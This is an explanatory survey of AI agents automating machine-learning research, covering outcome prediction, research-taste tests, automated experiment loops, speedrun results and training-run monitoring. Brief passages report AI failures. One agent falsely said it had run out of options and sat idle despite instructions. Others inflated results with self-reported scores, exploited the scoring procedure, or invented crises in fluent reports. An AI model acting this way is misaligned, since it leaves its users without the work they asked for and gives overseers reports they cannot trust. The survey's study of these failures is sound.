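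DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Choosing the more complex program was correct 50.8 percent of the time. The model's accuracy was 61.3 percent when it could read the data analysis and 56.7 percent when it saw only the task and the code, so part of the skill lies in matching a method to the data. The model picked the best of five programs 31 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

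Running the programs is also an imperfect way to pick the better one. An agent normally keeps the program with the better validation score, measured on data set aside from training. In this collection, that program did better on the final test only 72.2 percent of the time. The model's predictions therefore achieved about half of execution's advantage over guessing, and took seconds instead of hours.

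Zheng and colleagues then built the predictions into an agent. At each improvement step, it drafts ten candidate programs, uses predictions to compare them, and runs only the one predicted to perform best. On five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit, compared with an ordinary agent, it reached its best performance in a sixth of the time and considered 3.2 times as many candidates. The share of human competitors it beat was 6 percent higher. The sixfold speedup is a rough figure, because each task had only three runs and three of the five tasks also appeared in the set of pairs.

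Bansal and colleagues asked newer models a harder question. The models saw a program, its current score, a proposed change and the code for it, and had to predict the new score as a number. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49. R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so it ranges from 0 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect one. Opus 5.5 also predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82 percent of the ideas. Kimi K3 did worst, with an R² of 0.13 and the correct direction for 69 percent. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for recognising dog breeds.

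The 61.5 and 82 percent figures come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress between generations of models. One change to a program with a known score is probably easier to judge than two complete programs. Bansal and colleagues also spread the outcomes widely by asking, in half of the cases, for ideas that would worsen the score. An agent's own list contains only ideas that the agent expects to help, which makes the good ones harder to pick out. Always predicting "better" would have been right for 88 percent of the ideas that Fable 5.1 proposed as improvements and 52 percent of those from Kimi K3.

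Predictions are therefore mostly useful for ranking ideas. If predictions and outcomes follow a normal distribution, the idea that a model ranks first achieves on average √R² of the gain of the truly best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5 this is 70 percent. Suppose a team has ten plans that take 6,600 GPU-hours each. Running only the top-ranked plan would use 59,400 fewer GPU-hours than running all ten, and the team could still expect 70 percent of the best available gain. That holds only if the predictions are as good for language-model training as they were for these tasks, all of which finished within 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues did not test this. They also ran each idea only once, so part of what the models failed to predict may have been noise.

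Predictions are safer for deciding the order of experiments than for ruling ideas out. All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea raised the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. It also predicted that the dog-breed change would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the change raised it by 1.00, so an agent that ran only ideas with positive predictions would have missed this improvement.

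More reasoning improves the forecasts of the strongest models. For Opus 5.5, R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which Bansal and colleagues cite, reports that past results also improve forecasts, so a team has another reason to keep a complete ledger.

### Choosing what is worth testing

Forecasts can rank existing plans, but someone still has to think of good ones. Researchers call the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing "research taste".

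Anthropic used its researchers' working sessions with Claude between January and March 2026 to test whether a model could choose a better next step than the researcher had. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

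Anthropic chose these moments because the human decision had been poor, so 64 percent does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, and if every human decision is either poor or strong, the model's suggestions would be better half the time only if about two thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor. The 20 percent may understate the quality of the models' suggestions, since one that is as good as a strong human move doesn't count as better. The rise from 51 to 64 percent on the same moments is more informative than either figure alone, although the judge came from the same family as the models it judged.

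*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a larger decision, the choice between whole research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models' agreement rates were consistent with guessing.

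General ability does not seem to give a model this skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of individual models means little.

When two proposals answered the same question, the models sometimes failed because they gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent. Swapping the order of the proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

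The 77 percent figure also makes the human standard look stronger than it is. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 percent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. The paper's timings of 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them do average ten minutes each, and few people would commit months of work after so short a review.

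### New methods or familiar ones

An agent may also choose well simply by repeating what people have already done. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how far agents depart from human designs. For six tasks, among them recognising bird species and forecasting the weather, they collected 327 human reference entries. They broke each method down into modules and recorded which option it used in each one. The distance between an agent's method a and the set H of human methods is then

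d(a, H) = the smallest number of modules in which a differs from any method h in H.

A distance of 0 means that some person had already published the same combination. The measure ignores hyperparameters and small differences in code.

Six agents worked on each task, once with access to human papers and code and once without. They had up to 24 hours on a single GPU and could submit ten solutions. Of the 72 combinations of agent, task and access, 10 matched or beat the best human result, and 8 of those were on one task, classifying emotions in text. Of the agents' methods, 45.3 percent were identical to a human design at this level of detail, and another 28.4 percent differed from a human design in only one module. All ten successful combinations achieved their best result with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models.

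Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8 percent of the methods fell inside the space of human designs, but they defined that space broadly. If an agent invented a new option for an existing module, they added the option to the space and counted the method as inside it. Only a method with a different overall structure fell outside. A better measure of novelty is the share of individual choices with no human precedent in the collection, which was 4.7 percent. The study also has no human control group. Most new papers by people recombine known parts too, and an engineer with one day and one GPU would probably do the same.

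The agents' neglect of existing work is more worrying. Five of the six could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of 60 attempts. When they had papers and code at hand, they opened 5.4 percent of them. Having the material improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and worsened it in 15, and the agents' limited reading may explain why it didn't help more. This evidence suggests that a harness should require a literature search before each proposal.

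Novelty alone would not have helped these agents much. None of the 23 solutions with a new structure ranked in the top quarter for its task. In weather forecasting, though, the best solution differed from every human method in three modules, so larger departures from human methods can sometimes work well.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and checked how closely these resembled what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that research but matched its concrete approaches far less well. Together with the results of Yang and colleagues, this suggests that agents are better at reproducing existing methods than at anticipating future ones. However, resemblance to published work reflects fashion as well as quality, so a good idea that nobody else had would score badly.

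### Why the findings on taste differ

On one recent test, models already show better taste than experts in designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, drawing conclusions from each result. A separate coding agent implemented every experiment, so coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a GPU common in data centres. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a factor of 2.3 when compared with the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

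This result and that of *TASTE* seem to conflict because the two tests pose different problems. In Sherburn's tasks, a model that makes a poor first choice gets a poor result and can correct itself, and it never has to decide whether the problem is worth solving. In *TASTE*, a model reads two proposals and gives one verdict without any experimental results. Models do well when they can correct their work against a measurable target. For example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods significantly reduced these failures, and the improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark and to larger models.

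The same division appears outside machine learning. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The results also depend on which human work the agents are compared with. Sherburn's experts worked on the same problems for a limited time, while Yang and colleagues measured agents against the best result published in the field over several years. An agent could easily beat the experts but fall short of the best published result. Yang and colleagues also used older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Sherburn's test, only the score and the amount of computing used count, so a method is not penalized for copying a human design.

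The choice of measure can change the conclusion even within one test. The taste of the leading models in *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing saved. The doubling time is 14.6 months when taste is measured by final score, with no recent acceleration. A likely reason is that scores level off late in a run, so a slightly better score corresponds to a large difference in computing. Computing saved is the more relevant measure for a team that pays for GPU time, but it is little help in judging whether agents find solutions that people would have missed.

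No comparable measure exists for the choice of research questions. Baig and colleagues compared the models' choices with researchers' preferences but did not carry out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. To find out, someone would have to complete both projects in a pair and compare the results.

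## Searching through many experiments automatically

When a trial takes only minutes, a team can often skip the predictions and let an agent try hundreds of ideas, building on those that improve the score. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat this as a search problem. If S is the set of all programs the agent could write, and h(s) is the score that program s gets when it runs, the agent looks for

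s* = the program s in S with the highest h(s).

S is far too large to test completely, so the result depends on how many programs the agent can run and which ones it tries.

### The basic loop

Most of these systems run some version of the following loop.

```
best       = the baseline program
best_score = run and measure best
history    = [(best, best_score)]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent    = choose a program from history
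    candidate = parent with one change proposed by the agent
    score     = run and measure candidate
    add (candidate, score) to history
    if score is better than best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, score      (keep)
    otherwise:
        leave best unchanged                     (revert)

return best
```

As in Wong's experiments, only proposing the change requires a language model. A program that crashes gets no score. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the parent, the program to be changed.

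Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a very simple version called autoresearch in March 2026. The agent always starts from the best program so far and edits one file of training code. Each run trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and is scored by the loss on held-out text. According to the website Garry's List, the fixed time makes very different changes comparable. A larger network, for instance, counts as an improvement only if it learns enough in five minutes to make up for running more slowly.

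*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of less than 3 percent. Together, these changes also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. In shorter sessions, a larger share of trials led to changes that were kept, 15 of 83 in one and 29 of 276 in another. Most of these changes were to settings. Agents probably find the easy improvements first, although these sessions were not a controlled comparison.

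Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, which automatically searches over settings and network designs. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because an agent can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. The critics are partly right, since many of the changes were to settings that a conventional search could also have tuned. A fair test would give both methods the same computing budget, but Kahn does not report such a test.

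This approach requires trials that use little compute. On a single GPU, 700 runs of five minutes take about 58 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's standard small test takes 300 GPU-hours per run, so the same search would take 210,000 GPU-hours, more than the company used for all its experiments and debugging on SmolLM3. Karpathy expects large developers to have many agents tune small models, then test the most promising ideas at increasingly large scales.

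### Choosing which version to change

Autoresearch is a greedy method because it always works on the current best program. It wastes no trials on inferior versions, but it gets stuck when no single change helps. Suppose a new optimizer works well only with a lower learning rate. If the agent only changes the optimizer or only lowers the learning rate, the score falls and the loop reverts the change. The agent finds the good combination only if it happens to propose both changes at once.

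AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration) keeps every program in a tree, where each branch leads from a program to a changed version of it. The agent follows a fixed rule to choose each step. It first writes several different programs from scratch. After that, if a program has crashed and the agent has repair attempts left, it tries to fix the program. Otherwise it makes one change to a working program, usually the best one. The agent is given a summary of earlier attempts, with their scores and settings, instead of the full logs.

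This protects AIDE against a poor first draft. But once the drafts exist, AIDE mostly improves the best program, so it can get stuck much as autoresearch does. Some successors return to other branches more often. The second version of The AI Scientist searches a tree in several stages and keeps a written journal. AIRA uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches with good average scores but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The averages become reliable only after many trials, which is a serious drawback when each trial is a training run.

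An evolutionary method keeps a population of programs and sometimes builds on weaker ones. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, rank the N programs in the population from best to worst. If r(i) is the rank of program i, with 1 for the best, the probability of choosing it as a parent is

p(i) = (N − r(i) + 1)^(1/T) / Σ (N − r(j) + 1)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all programs j. A low T favours the best programs, and a high T spreads the choices more evenly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T to 0.2. With ten programs, the best then has a 45 percent chance of selection, the runner-up has 27 percent, and the bottom five share 2 percent. With a hundred programs, the best has only about a 6 percent chance, so the search becomes less greedy as the population grows. In 15 percent of trials, the agent combines two parents instead of changing one.

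Evolutionary search can keep an idea that lowers the score at first but later leads to a better program. However, it uses part of its budget on programs that never become useful, and even a varied population may stay close to the starting point.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine learning tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each ran three separate rounds of 100 trials on each task. The score is the improvement on held-out data as a fraction of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 70 to 80 percent scores 0.1. A result worse than the baseline scores zero.

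| Agent | How it chooses what to change | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | Tree search in stages, with a journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Always the best program | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search from several drafts | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | Separate ideas that do not build on one another | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

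The simplest method almost tied for first place, but the averages depend heavily on a few tasks. One privacy task accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap between autoresearch and OpenEvolve, so the table is weak evidence that greedy search generally beats evolution.

Zou and colleagues think the best method depends on how often small changes help. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth on tasks where they rarely did. The researchers therefore built a seventh agent that starts greedy. After a set number of trials without improvement, it switches to working on several of its best earlier programs in turn. It averaged 0.208, the highest score. The researchers grouped the tasks after seeing the results and tested the new agent on the same 18 tasks whose results had led them to build it, so its advantage may shrink on other tasks. Still, the switch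 is easy to add and needs no prior knowledge of the task.

The choice of search method may also matter less than the range of changes the agent can make. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate evolutionary systems with two simple methods. On problems about mathematical bounds, both kinds performed similarly when they searched the same set of programs, and widening that set improved both. A team setting up a loop should therefore decide carefully what the agent may edit before working on a sophisticated selection rule.

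### Running trials in parallel

Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one trial at a time can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day on demanding machine learning competitions. Their system uses eight GPUs, each with its own agent, which starts a new trial as soon as it finishes the last one. They tested several versions of the system on 30 competitions and measured the percentage of human entrants that each version would have beaten.

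| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, shared population | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs, shared population | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, every attempt starts from scratch | 64.0 | 65.2 |

After three days, eight agents that shared nothing did about as well as a single agent on one GPU. Extra GPUs helped much more when the agents could build on one another's programs. Any difference between four and eight GPUs was too small to detect, given a standard error of about 3.5 points on each figure.

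Reliable scoring had an even larger effect. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, the eight-GPU system reached only 56.8 after one day and 56.3 after three, partly because a loop that keeps the best of many noisy scores also keeps results that scored well by luck.

### MiniMax's loops

The program that an agent improves can also be a harness. MiniMax had its model M2.7 improve the harness that another model used for programming. In each round, M2.7 studied the records of failed tasks, planned a change, edited the harness, ran the tests, and kept or reverted the change. It did this for more than 100 rounds without human help. It found better sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token and how strongly it avoids repetition. It also wrote more specific instructions and added a check for when the agent was repeating itself. MiniMax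 reports a 30 percent improvement on internal tests.

The 30 percent is hard to interpret because MiniMax does not give the starting score or say whether the final tests included tasks that the loop had not used to choose its changes. Noisy tests are a known problem in this kind of search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, the noise led every automated method to choose a harness that did worse than a simple majority vote.

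MiniMax also let M2.7 compete in 22 past machine learning competitions, each small enough to run on one modest GPU. After each round, the agent wrote a short memory file and criticised its own result, then used both to plan the next round. In the best of three 24-hour trials, M2.7 won nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze. Across the three trials, it won a medal in an average of 66.6 percent of the competitions, compared with 75.7 percent for Opus 4.6 and 71.2 percent for GPT-5.4. These results are better evidence than the internal tests because the medal thresholds come from human leaderboards. But MiniMax did not run the same model without the memory file and self-criticism, so the results do not show how much they contributed.

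### Longer searches with a fixed target

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

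The rise from 3 to 52 on the same test is strong evidence of progress at this task, but the factor depends on how inefficient the original code was. Developers have already optimised their large training runs heavily, so the result does not mean that those runs, let alone AI development as a whole, could become 52 times as fast. The human figure is for a single working day, so it does not show how much a person could speed up the code in a week.

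The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as efficiently as possible, offers a harder comparison because people have been improving the same program for years. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that leading models struggled to reproduce known improvements from this contest, even with detailed hints, but a year later agents were setting records.

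Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked for two weeks on one track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimizer, its settings and the model's starting parameters. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used around 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the human entry they were trying to beat.

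Both agents could read other contestants' work and relied on it heavily. In one phase, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

They also got stuck in different ways. Claude Code repeatedly said it had run out of options and waited for a person, despite instructions to continue. In its first session, this left it idle for about 22 hours. Codex kept working but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Both tended to add new components without checking whether the old ones still helped. When Claude Code did remove some components and retune the rest, it saved about 20 steps. People intervened around 100 times in total, mostly to check on progress.

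Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports a larger test with 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight GPUs and no internet access. The company suspected that agents in earlier experiments had focused too much on existing entries to come up with new ideas. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. To set a record, an agent had to train its program eight times with seeds it could not change, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

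Most models had at least three runs, and after about 24 hours the company continued only the most promising one. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the share of the gap to the human record that the agent closed, calculated as (3,290 − best result) / (3,290 − 2,600).

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days taken | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
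| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3, Prime Intellect's harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Kimi K3, its developer's harness | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model with the same harness differed by about 54 steps, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Fable 5's best run also lasted three times as long as Opus 5's. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance. Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether it compared models at equal time, number of experiments or number of tokens.

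Almost all the models found similar ideas, so the gap came mostly from how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after one unlucky seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful method because of its own scaling errors. Stronger models repeated borderline results with more seeds. After adopting a change, they checked whether older changes still helped and retried ideas that had failed. Fable 5 also began to test pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together, which a purely greedy loop misses.

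None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that human ideas had contributed a lot to the records in May. It reached 2,950 steps with access to other entries, but only 3,234 without them. The run without access lasted about a day and had far less computing power, so lack of access explains only part of the difference.

### Tuning or new ideas

If agents mostly recombine and tune known methods, it matters how much progress comes from such work. METR (2026) examined all 77 records on another track of the speedrun, where contestants try to minimise training time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

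METR classified the records by where each idea came from and how deep it was. Shallow changes included upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting, and moderate ones required some expertise. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast. Because speedups multiply, the deeper ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
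|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0 times |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6 times |

This suggests that an agent can contribute a great deal without inventing anything. But the figures understate the value of new ideas in two ways. Someone had to invent the imported methods, so the contest benefited from research that the figures don't count. New methods can also be useful far beyond the contest. The optimizer Muon, which appeared in the third record, was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Inventions also became more important as the contest went on, accounting for only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later ones, probably because contestants had already used most of the suitable published methods.

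Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents made calculations and memory access more efficient and adjusted training schedules. METR rated none of these ideas as deep. One agent also noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR warns against reading much into four records, which look similar to recent records set by people. It is also unclear how much the human partners directed the work and how many failed attempts came first.

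### Open research problems

Agents can use the same loop on a research question if someone can turn progress into a score. In a project from April 2026, Anthropic gave agents a problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The weak supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters, and the strong one had four billion. The score was

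gap recovered = (strong model's result − supervisor's result) / (ceiling − supervisor's result),

where the ceiling is the strong model's result when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60, the ceiling was 80 and the strong model reached 75, the method would have recovered 75 percent of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent. The agents, which could share their findings, recovered 97 percent after five more days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The result shows that a developer can buy a large amount of this kind of research quickly and fairly cheaply. It does not show that an agent is better than a person per hour of work, because the agents had far more working time than two people have in a week.

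Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating such research is already practical. This is reasonable for problems where results can be scored quickly and reliably. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious limitation because the research is meant to help supervise models more capable than the small ones in the experiment. The agents may have found methods that work only for one pair of models and one set of tests. Using a larger model in the final check would help reveal this, although each trial at that scale costs more.

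The August 2026 project on reducing deception, sycophancy and other failures in small open models had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner required the agents to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities, so a trick that worked on only one test was less likely to succeed. The best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, which is encouraging, but that model is still far smaller than production models.

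The researchers also compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers. According to Anthropic, the agents' best ideas closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the average human idea closed 20 percent. Some of the difference comes from selecting the agents' best ideas after testing, so a comparison with the best human ideas would be more informative.

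## Monitoring a training run

A search made up of five-minute trials needs little supervision, because a bad trial wastes only five minutes. But if a fault appears on the second day of a month-long run and nobody notices until the final evaluation, the team loses almost the whole run.

### What to watch

Most training programs write metrics to a log after every step, which is one adjustment of the parameters. The table lists the most useful signals. The last five apply to reinforcement learning.

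| Signal | Change | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Sudden jump | Unusual data, a learning rate that is too high, a numerical error |
| Gradient size | Sudden jump | An unusually large adjustment, often part of a jump in the loss |
| Throughput | Drop | A slow machine, or GPUs waiting for data or for another program |
| Memory use | Steady climb | A memory leak that will eventually crash the run |
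| Validation score | Gets worse while training loss improves | The model is memorising its training data |
| Reward | Rises while a held-out score falls | The model is exploiting the scoring procedure |
| Spread of rewards | Falls to zero | All attempts at a task score the same, so the model learns nothing from it |
| Answer length | Climbs while accuracy stays flat | Training favours padding |
| Output diversity | Collapses or surges | The model repeats one kind of answer, or its output is becoming random |
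| Distance from the starting model | Sudden jump or unlimited growth | Unstable training, or exploitation of the scoring procedure |

Training loss can rise while a model is still improving. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a run in which the average training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 between 150 and 250 billion tokens, while the loss on held-out text fell from 2.65 to 2.61. The training data had changed. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a metric that shifted because the team had halved the number of GPU groups that share each batch. A monitor therefore needs a record of changes to the data and machines alongside the metrics.

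To recognise a sudden jump, a program can compare the loss with its recent history. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, uses the score

z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826 · MAD(t)).

Here y(t) is the current loss, and m(t) is the median loss over a recent window covering 1 percent of the run. MAD(t) is the median distance of the losses in that window from their running median. The factor 1.4826 scales MAD(t) to be comparable with a standard deviation. A step with z above 5 counts as a spike. In the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 in one step, giving a z of about 15, and training continued unaffected. Half of the spikes in the first phase of that model's training lasted four steps or fewer.

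The gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment indicated by the latest batch. Its size gave little warning of spikes in *K2-Horizon*. When it rose by one standard deviation over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike nearly doubled, but that rise may already be part of the spike. Increases 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect on the odds.

Memory and disk problems are easier to predict. If a run uses 60 of 80 gigabytes of memory and its use grows by 0.05 gigabytes per step, it will crash in about 400 steps. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, describes a memory leak that crashed runs between steps 200 and 500. Another run crashed around step 80 because old checkpoints had filled the disk. In a third failure, the GPUs were only about 5 percent busy during training because the system kept copying the model's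 weights between two programs.

Validation scores are informative but can be erratic. During later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, its scores fell by about 28 points on a knowledge test and about 15 on a mathematics test at one checkpoint, with no spike in the loss. Both had recovered by the next evaluation. A team that sees one bad score should evaluate the checkpoint again before changing anything.

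Reinforcement learning needs more signals because the model trains on its own output. Developers usually measure the diversity of this output as entropy. If the model gives possible next token i the probability p(i), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i).

Entropy is 0.69 when the model is evenly split between two tokens, and near zero when it almost always picks the same one. In a typical collapse that Verma describes, average entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, and the model's answers to the same task become identical. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, as a starting point for each team to adjust. An upper limit is also useful, because *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that in small models trained as agents, entropy surged after the reward had levelled off, and in some runs the reward then collapsed.

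The spread of rewards matters because a common training method has the model attempt each task several times and favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores the same, there are none to favour, even though the average reward can look healthy. Another signal is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. Verma suggests a limit of about 0.5.

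Averages can miss a problem that affects only some steps. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes training a model to use tools. In the text after tool calls, the largest differences between the model's probabilities and those of the reference model grew steadily, but average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence stayed stable. A monitor can catch this by tracking the 95th percentile of the differences separately for text before and after tool calls. The experiments were small, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

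### Cheap checks first

A language model doesn't need to read all these numbers continuously. Every 15 minutes, the monitoring script in *Deep Researcher Agent* checks that the training process is alive, reads the last 50 lines of the log, and confirms that the GPU is busy. The GPU check catches a process that still exists but has stopped working. The script calls the language model only when the process ends, much as Meta's agent sleeps until its jobs finish. Deep Researcher Agent also has to run the program for about two steps before each launch. This dry run caught errors in 18 percent of planned experiments, and fewer than 3 percent of the runs that passed it crashed later.

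The reported cost of $0.08 per 24-hour cycle is based on eight hours of training. It equals the cost of planning ($0.05) plus analysing results ($0.03), but the paper's breakdown lists another $0.08 for writing and launching the code, so the true cost is probably closer to $0.16.

A model that read the log every five minutes would make 288 calls a day. *Deep Researcher Agent* prices 96 such calls, with about 2,000 tokens each, at $0.50, so 288 would cost $1.50. The paper's introduction puts the cost of frequent checks at more than $50 a day, but a cost that high would require much longer inputs. At the same price per token, 288 calls with 100,000 tokens each would cost about $75.

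Even that is small compared with the cost of a large run. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, 512 of them cost about $24,600 a day. The better reason to use a script is that it can check every step and always applies the same rule to the same numbers.

In *Deep Researcher Agent*, nothing evaluates the metrics until the process ends, so a run whose loss has exploded can keep a GPU busy for hours. A better arrangement has three layers. Fixed rules constantly check for invalid numbers, loss spikes, falling throughput, growing memory use and a log that has stopped updating. When a rule triggers an alarm, the harness calls a language model and gives it the recent metrics, the latest changes to the system and the history of earlier alarms. The model dismisses the alarm, takes an action the team has allowed in advance, or alerts an engineer.

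The model also needs an explanation of what the metrics mean. In *LLMZero* (2026), a model decides whether to stop a reinforcement learning run using plots that compare the run with the best earlier one. People wrote the descriptions of the metrics, and the model's instructions include the rule that a spike in KL divergence followed by falling reward means the run has collapsed.

Faulty data can mislead a model that reads logs through tools. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested three leading models with tools that sometimes returned wrong data without an error message. Without safeguards, the models reported wrong counts in 59 to 89 percent of the affected runs. Telling them to check the data themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5 percent, but their accuracy on correct data fell from 92 to 20 percent, apparently because they mostly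 refused to answer. The tests did not involve training logs, but they suggest that a script should check the log before a model reads it, for instance by confirming that step numbers increase and timestamps are recent.

The model can also invent a problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of failures in a working agent system, warns of fluent reports about crises that do not exist. Each alert should therefore include the original numbers so an engineer can check it quickly.

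### How false alarms add up

Suppose a script checks a run once a minute for 30 days, which makes 43,200 checks. If each check has a 0.1 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the script will raise about 43 false alarms. Suppose that ten real faults also occur and the script detects nine of them. The share of alarms that are real is then

9 / (9 + 43) ≈ 17 percent.

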